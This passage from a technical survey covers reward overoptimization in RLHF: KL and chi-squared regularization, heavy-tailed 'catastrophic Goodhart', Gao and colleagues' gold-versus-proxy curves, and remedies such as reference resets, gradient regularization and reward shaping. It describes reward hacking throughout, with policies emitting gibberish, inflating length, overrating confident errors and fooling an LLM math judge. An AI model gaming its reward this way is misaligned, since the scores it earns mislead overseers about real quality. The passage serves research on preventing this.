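### A finite optimum can still be concentrated

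*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum is unique and gives some probability to everything the reference policy could produce. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same answer every time.

"Some probability" can be extremely small, though. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues consider β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. A policy that collapses under these settings has therefore optimized its objective correctly. Sinha and colleagues likewise say that the KL penalty counters the pressure toward a single outcome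 only when it is carefully tuned.

Tuning β can't change the relative probabilities of correct answers when they all earn the same reward, as in most mathematics training. The reward terms in the log-odds formula cancel, leaving the reference policy's ratio. If one correct method starts out 15 times as common as another, it is still 15 times as common at the optimum for every β. A lower β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without favoring the rarer correct ones.

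When a rarer response has the higher score, β decides which of the two wins. They are equally likely at the optimum if

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)],

and below that value the rarer, higher-scoring response y₂ takes over. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues had two groups of good responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the log-probabilities of typical members were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.25/1.9 = 0.13. The trained policy did switch its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

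The same rule applies to a response that the reward model overrates. Suppose a string of nonsense scores 5 points more than a good answer but is e⁵⁰ times less likely under the reference policy. At the optimum, the nonsense is more likely than the good answer only if β is below 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. Rarer responses get a bonus equal to β times the gap between their log-probability and that of a common good response, which makes all responses above the threshold equally likely at the optimum. In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, this made outputs more varied without reducing their quality. But the threshold is based on the same reward, so a response that the reward model scores too highly also gets the bonus.

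### Putting the KL term in the reward or in the loss

The formula for π* describes the outcome of training only if the updates follow the gradient of the penalized objective. PPO subtracts the sampled log-ratio from the reward and treats it as a constant, which gives the correct gradient on average when the responses come from the current policy. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates that estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this generally doesn't produce the gradient of the divergence.

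With the plain log-ratio, the result is no restraint at all. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and the "penalty" contributes only noise. GRPO uses a different estimate,

π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π).

In the loss, this pulls the policy toward the reference policy, but its average gradient equals the gradient of the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), computed token by token, so the optimum is no longer π*.

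In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with each combination. The plain log-ratio in the loss often made training unstable, and GRPO's estimate in the reward made it collapse. The two usual combinations were stable. With β = 0.05, PPO's placement outperformed GRPO's. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

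### Heavy-tailed scores

A correct gradient and a well-chosen β do not help if the penalized objective has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can happen when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t increases. Formally, if X is the score of a response from the reference policy, then e^(at) · P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every a > 0.

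Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then no matter how high the target score or how small the KL budget, some policy has a mean score above the target and a KL divergence within the budget. If the scores are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean score, and as the divergence goes to zero, the mean returns to the reference policy's.

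Their proof constructs the policy. Choose a threshold t and a gain c, and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another. Scale everything else down slightly to make room. Each bit of probability moved up gains at least about t points, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most roughly

(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

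When the tail is heavy, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty shrinks toward zero as the threshold t rises. A language model can in principle produce the distribution this requires, because the score depends only on the finished text and a policy can represent any distribution over texts.

For a concrete case, let P(X > t) = t⁻² for all t above 1. The mean score is 2. One response in 100 million scores above 10,000, and those responses average 20,000. Now raise their combined probability to 0.1%. The mean increases by

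0.001 × (20,000 − 2) ≈ 20 points,

and the KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × log 0.999 = 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats.

With β = 0.05, the penalty for this is about 0.0005 points. Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because the same gain incurs an even smaller penalty at a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Share of responses moved above it | Gain in mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
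| 100 | 10% | 20 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00001% | 20 | 0.000002 |

If scores were normally distributed, 0.01 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.15 standard deviations. The same limit applies to the true reward if it is normally distributed. The policy in the second row could therefore gain 20 points of reward score while the quality of its answers improved by at most 0.15 standard deviations, and possibly not at all. Kwa and colleagues call an enormous score with no improvement over the starting model "catastrophic Goodhart". It would be hard to notice, because the policy behaves like the reference policy in 999 responses out of 1,000. Someone who read 100 samples would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

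Selecting responses by score instead of applying a KL penalty has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a policy that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises.

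### The tails of two reward models

A reward model for text of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so it cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore asked whether a heavy-tailed distribution fits the scores well over their range. They examined a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each reward model. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous because they had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal curve, but a standard estimate of tail weight was consistent with a light tail. They then used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. These scores were close to normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. This second test is more relevant because a real reference policy writes sentences,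 not random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 reaches only about 4 standard deviations above the mean. To find higher scores, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain only 0.02 points. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the mean score by 5 standard deviations.

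The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a rare response with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavier tails than the rewards from these two models, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. Their example is a stock-trading agent rewarded by its profits, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

### Light tails, independence and training

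Light tails make the penalty effective only under a further assumption. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the reward model's error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward at the penalized optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit.

The reason is visible in the formula for π*. The weight exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and with independence the two factors act separately. The policy tilts toward high true reward exactly as it would with a perfect reward model, and it tilts toward high error at the same time. If V has a standard deviation of 0.8 and X of 0.6, both normal, then β = 0.1 raises the score by 10 points, of which 6.4 are real and 3.6 are error. The score is inflated, but a lower β still means better answers. (For the optimum to exist at every β, the tails must also be lighter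 than every exponential, which is stricter than the paper's definition of light-tailed.)

Real errors probably depend on quality. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall under heavy optimization, which the theorem rules out for independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, since the features that give a text a large error may be ones that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones.

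A modest amount of dependence is enough to break the guarantee, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, V follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad responses, but on those with V between −1 and 1 its error has a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then nearly all come from mediocre responses with a lucky error. However high the score goes, the average true reward never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out to 1, because the better of the mediocre responses need less luck.)

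The heavy-tail theorem proves that terrible policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow during training, which might let the true reward grow as well. PPO also has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. In the worked example, a response scoring above 10,000 appears once in 100 million samples, so a run of 2 million episodes has about a 2% chance of producing one, unless responses with intermediate scores lead the policy toward it.

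Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about training that caps the KL divergence or holds it at a target, as the adaptive β controller does. They consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large the error is. The policy can keep raising its score by exploiting larger errors, but this increases the divergence. To keep the divergence fixed, it can lower the quality of its ordinary answers. Once the average score is large, this reduces the score much less than exploiting errors less often would. Kwa and colleagues expect the true reward to end up near the reference policy's, but their argument is informal.

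### χ² regularization

According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence from a reference policy was still the regularizer in most RLHF implementations in 2026, and many alternatives disappeared by the next model in the same line of research. One alternative with a theoretical case behind it is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Let w be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Then

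χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of (w − 1)² over responses from the reference policy.

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of w, so it stays small when a policy makes a very rare response much more common. The χ² divergence depends on w², so it grows much faster. In the heavy-tailed example, responses above 10,000 become 100,000 times as likely, and χ² is about 10⁻⁸ × (10⁵)² = 100. χ² is also about 100 in every other row of that table, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence needed for the gain, and a strong enough χ² penalty rules out all of these policies.

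Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a bound that explains the appeal. If the reward model's error has standard deviation σ_e on the reference policy's responses, then

|true gain − gain in score| ≤ σ_e · √χ².

The bound follows from one application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and no smaller bound holds in general. It requires only that the error have a finite standard deviation, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors. Bakshi and Bose credit Huang and colleagues with showing earlier that, for language models, χ² regularization gives guarantees that KL regularization cannot.

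If the objective is the mean score minus (λ/2) · χ², the optimal weight is

w = max(0, (r − c)/λ),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, the difference is large:

| Coefficient (β or λ) | Gain in mean score with KL penalty | Gain in mean score with χ² penalty | Share of the reference policy's responses kept under χ² |
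|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.6 | 2.6% |

The coefficients aren't directly comparable, but reducing λ tenfold adds less than one standard deviation to the gain, while reducing β tenfold multiplies the gain by ten. The χ² optimum also assigns zero probability to every response that scores below c.

Bakshi and Bose show that choosing λ so that λ · √χ² equals σ_e gives the best guarantee. They also show that no guarantee is possible when σ_e is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores. Any policy's gain in score is at most that standard deviation times √χ², so errors could cancel the whole gain, and the safest choice is not to optimize at all.

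The guarantee becomes useless at the KL distances common in RLHF. For a Gaussian tilt, χ² = e^(2·KL) − 1, so at 10 nats the error bound is about 22,000 times σ_e. To keep the bound at σ_e, such a policy would have to stay within 0.35 nats of the reference policy. That would avoid extreme scores but also lose most of what RLHF normally gains.

"Goodhart in the Planner" studies robots, not language models. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations proposes a sequence of actions. A planner then samples 256 sequences near it, scores them with a reward model learned from human or simulated preferences, and executes a weighted average. Searching harder for high scores reduced the true reward by up to 76%. When the reward model was trained on human labels, the planner failed in all 20 runs of a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, although the imitation policy had succeeded in all 10 of its own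 runs.

The χ² rule, with σ_e estimated from 100 ranked pairs of plans, was the safest correction that Bakshi and Bose tested. It prevented most of the damage on two robot-arm tasks, where it kept 86–94% of the reward that the imitation policy earned without searching. It was overcautious on tasks where searching helped, and it can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

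## What experiments found as scores rose

We can explain from theory how a weakly restrained policy can reach extreme scores, but we need experiments to learn what its answers will look like and when they will start to get worse. OpenAI researchers ran early experiments on both questions in 2019 and 2020.

### Early evidence

Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy with no KL penalty to continue book excerpts in a positive tone, using the sentiment classifier described earlier as the source of reward. They print two continuations for each of three excerpts: a love story, an argument about a dress, and a conversation about an airplane that exploded. All six are the same: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

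Another run used an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats over 24 tokens. That is 1.25 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about 3.5 equally likely tokens each time. The continuations differed from one another, but they were still gibberish built from a small stock of words such as "instantly", "Liam" and "Love this ride". The average score was again about 8. Unlike the KL penalty, the entropy bonus didn't keep the policy close to ordinary language. With the KL penalty, a policy trained against the same classifier produced readable sentences such as "He was a real hero to the people in town."

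This experiment provides little evidence about errors in a reward model trained on human preferences. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so removing the penalty also removed part of the task.

Stiennon and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained policies with a range of β values against an early version of their learned reward model, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization, labelers' preference for them fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, with people liking summaries less when the reward model rated them higher.

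The appendix has samples from a policy 250 nats from its starting point. For a 48-token summary, that is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely as it was before training. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts follow nearly the same pattern. Someone "stubbornly" does something, "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a profane plea for change and "pls halp".

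Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the post. The details are less reliable. One user had called his girlfriend secretive about social networks, but the summary described her as "obsessively snooping".

ROUGE, an older metric that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, breaks down in the same way as learned reward models. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimize ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the models trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models still agreed with them 62% of the time.

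### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring how quality changes as optimization increases takes far more human labels than most projects can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

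They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except for one set that tested the penalty.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, set to 0 at the start, closely followed these curves:

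best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

PPO: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the measurements separately for each of the two methods. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which was 0 in these PPO runs.

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β).

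For PPO, the slope is α − β·log d − β, so the peak is at

d = √KL = exp(α/β − 1), with a value of β · exp(α/β − 1).

The best-of-n gold score reaches its maximum at a distance of α/(2β), although one figure caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. After the peak, the best-of-n curve falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The PPO curve falls back to its starting level at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

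PPO's peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so small changes in β move it a long way. The table shows this for α = 0.6 and three values of β, all chosen for illustration.

| Fitted β | √KL at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gold score | KL where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 | 16 | 1.01 | 122 |
| 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

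Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in the idealized run, so √KL was roughly proportional to the number of steps. In the table, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.20 therefore means the gold score peaks after about 2.7 times as many steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For PPO, they fitted the formula to small divergences and checked it at larger ones, but they had already seen the full range when they chose it. The PPO formula is also wrong very close to zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made the extrapolation much worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

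### Two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues connect α and β to two forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

That share was 64% in the earlier example of independent errors. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to this effect.

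They think a falling gold score comes mostly from a different effect, extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's outputs leave the range that the proxy learned from and relationships that held inside that range no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They link this effect to β. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

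The fitted formula also makes a prediction about collecting new labels during training. Suppose a run of total distance d has k equal stages, with a freshly trained reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

The extra stages add β·d·log k. In the middle row of the table, four stages would add 1.4 to a peak of 1.01. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages are too short. New labels wouldn't remove the regressional error, because the added term doesn't involve α.

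### Size and data

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore delays the decline more than it speeds up the early gains.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average validation loss to 0.686, and repeating the same data for four passes barely reduced it further, to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold scores.

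Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size or data, and found weak evidence for this. Zheng and colleagues' reward models reached nearly their final accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version. This is a reason for caution, because accuracy on held-out comparisons evidently didn't reflect something that mattered under optimization.

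Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found little difference in how much the two exploited the reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Because the study tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that larger policies don't exploit a reward model more. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which theirs were not.

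### Best-of-n compared with PPO

PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimize, so comparing the methods at equal KL makes PPO seem slower to improve and less prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence.

At equal proxy scores, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO's gold score was lower at first but peaked higher.

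These curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. The table shows the answers best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
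| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores a tornado above the correct answer, but the gold model is also wrong, since it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture the gap between the gold labels and what people actually want. The proxy and gold models also share an architecture, so they may share errors that human judges would notice.

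### Does a KL penalty improve quality or only stop training earlier?

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty coefficients with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so a penalty didn't improve the score at a given divergence. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run there.

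In this experiment, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between the two was larger. The higher proxy score fits the theory. The penalized optimum has the highest possible proxy score for its KL divergence, so a penalty that brings the policy closer to this optimum should raise the proxy score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that the experimental result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

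Even if the penalty only works like early stopping, it can be useful because the run settles by itself. But choosing a coefficient that makes the policy settle near the peak takes about the same knowledge as choosing when to stop.

Zheng and colleagues viewed the KL penalty more favorably. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese language model and found that basic PPO eventually collapsed into a few high-scoring patterns. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 made training more stable and let it run longer. Changing PPO's clipping range made little difference to stability. An entropy bonus could work as well as the penalty, but changing one of its settings by 10% made training fail.

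Across runs with different penalty weights, the weaker the penalty was, the higher the reward score rose and the further the policy drifted. Win rates for the individual weights weren't reported, so the comparison shows that the penalty controls drift, but not whether it leads to better answers at a given KL.

The full recipe improved the answers. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human annotators preferred its responses 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5% of the time. On helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%. But the recipe combined the KL penalty with several other changes, including normalized and clipped rewards and a pretrained critic, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty.

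### Reference resets and gradient regularization

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the KL penalty with no regularization and with two alternatives.

One alternative, reference resets, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. In most of their experiments this happened every 200 steps. If training reached the penalized optimum before each reset, k stages with coefficient β would give

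π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β),

the same optimum as a single stage with coefficient β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 should thus match one long stage at β = 0.06.

The other alternative, gradient regularization, drops the KL penalty. It maximizes

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength. A steep gradient means that a tiny change in the policy would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that narrow, steep peaks in the reward are more likely to be errors, because small differences between answers should rarely make a large difference to their true quality. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so it doesn't apply directly to text.

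The program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how sharply the reward surface curves, and the program uses it to correct the update. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

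Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the comparisons for the reward model and later judged the trained policies against reference answers. The table gives the win rates.

| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
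| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat no regularization at every size, by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points. Gradient regularization did best, but its lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because the middle column shows only one of three complete repetitions, each with a new fine-tuned model and reward model. Across all three repetitions, win rates averaged 30.4% for the KL penalty, 30.6% for resets and 32.6% for gradient regularization. The KL penalty's results ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, so the starting models affected win rates more than the choice among these three methods did. In the repetition with the highest win rates, resets did best.

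Their summarization experiments are closer to those of Gao and colleagues. The gold judge was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and the policies were Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models. Reference resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen model. Resets made no real difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% without, 82.0% with).

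For the smaller Pythia model, resets achieved higher gold scores than any fixed β or a gradually lowered β at the same KL divergence from the starting model. After 1,200 steps, the run with β = 0.3 and resets had a similar proxy score to the run with β = 0.06 and no resets, as the formula predicts, but its gold score was much higher. KL divergence alone therefore didn't determine quality in this setting.

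Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because they lead the policy to flatter regions of the reward. After each reset, the gradient spiked and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward surface became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. This suggests they are right, but the three quantities could also move together for another reason.

### Why the results differ

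The most obvious difference between the two studies is that Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at the same KL divergence, while Ackermann and colleagues compared the best policy from each method, whatever its KL divergence. A method can score as well as another at every KL divergence and still do worse overall if its training ends at one where scores are low.

Early stopping should remove much of that difference, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped their AlpacaFarm runs early, based on the win rate during training. If the KL penalty only stopped training sooner, the unregularized runs should have come close to the penalized ones. They didn't, which is some evidence that the penalty also improves the path that training takes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the search for the best coefficient allowed up to five attempts with the KL penalty at each size, while the unregularized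 method had no coefficient to tune.

The algorithms also differ. Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping already slows the policy's drift, so an explicit penalty had less drift to prevent. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, where this clipping has no effect, so only the learning rate and gradient clipping restrain an unregularized run. They also put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, which, as explained earlier, pulls the policy in a somewhat different direction.

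The quality of the reward also matters. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and checked the answers with either a program or a small language model. The language model checker was given the correct answer but was still easy to fool. The table shows the true accuracy after training.

| Training method | Program, 0.5 billion parameters | Program, 1.5 billion | Language model, 0.5 billion | Language model, 1.5 billion |
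|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program was the checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and did not help the larger one. When the language model was the judge, the larger model reached 55.5% accuracy with the penalty and 1.9% without it. Accuracy peaked early in the unregularized runs with a smaller model, so stopping sooner might have prevented some of the damage. This pattern fits recent practice. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, though those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

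### What the text looked like

The most common symptom is excessive length. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit also shortened the summary, those rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Their policies learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over supervised training. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

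Reward models can also give high scores to confident errors. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs where their reward models' scores differed most from human preferences. In Chinese, the overrated answers were longer and often contained invented facts. In English, the reward model gave low scores to answers that acknowledged a lack of information. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the reward model scored an answer that called kleicha a kind of porridge above one that asked for more details.

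Other symptoms depend on the reward. The sentiment classifier led to repeated adverbs, and the summarization reward model led to a fixed template of complaints. When the language model judged math, the unregularized policy of Ackermann and colleagues added many brackets and made-up HTML tags. These patterns are easy to notice in a few samples, but a tendency toward longer or more confident answers is harder to spot because each answer may look fine by itself.

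### Warning signs during training

The reward score and the training loss can both look healthy while quality falls. In the basic PPO runs of Zheng and colleagues, the loss converged and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. Three other measurements changed markedly when the reward score and human judgment came apart:

- The responses became longer.
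- The KL divergence from the reference policy rose.
- Perplexity fell. This is a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own next token, so a low value suggests that the policy has settled into fixed patterns.

Tracking response length and perplexity requires no new human labels. But both also shifted early in runs that stayed stable, so a gradual change is weaker evidence of collapse than a sudden one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the early shift reflects a bias in the reward model.

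On held-out prompts, the distribution of reward scores kept its shape during stable training and developed a long tail after the collapse. An average over all prompts would hide this tail, which probably appeared because some prompts allowed much higher scores than others once the policy had found a trick for raising them. These were the trained policy's scores, whereas the condition in the heavy-tail theorem concerns the reference policy's scores.

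Ackermann and colleagues identify the size of the gradient as another sign that a policy is exploiting its reward. In their math experiments with a language model as judge, the gradient grew as the unregularized policy started to exploit the judge and the policy's true accuracy fell. They warn that this sign could mislead if the reward has a broad, flat region of wrong answers with high scores, because a policy there would have a small gradient and look safe.

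## Bounding or correcting the reward itself

Ratio clipping and the KL penalty restrain the policy but don't change the reward model's score. Researchers can also change the score itself, either by limiting how much a very high score adds to the reward or by making the scores more accurate.

### Ceilings and sigmoids

The simplest change is to cap the reward. If the program replaces every score above 5 with 5, PPO gets no extra reward for raising a response's score from 5 to 30. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering the cap improved the policy's win rate, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

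Their own method, Preference As Reward, replaces the hard ceiling with a gradual curve. The reference policy writes M responses to the prompt, y_1 to y_M, and the policy's response y earns

shaped reward = (1/M) · [σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_1)) + … + σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_M))].

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the predicted probability that a person prefers the policy's response to that reference response. The subtraction also cancels any offset that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt. Fu and colleagues used ten reference responses by default, but using only one worked about as well.

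The table assumes a single reference response with a score of 0.

| Raw score | Shaped reward | Gain from one more raw point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 |
| 30 | 1 − 10⁻¹³ | 0.00000000000006 |

Raising the raw score from 3 to 30 adds only 0.047 to the shaped reward. With the β = 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the 27-point raw gain would offset the penalty on up to 5,400 nats of extra KL divergence, while the shaped gain offsets the penalty on only 9.5.

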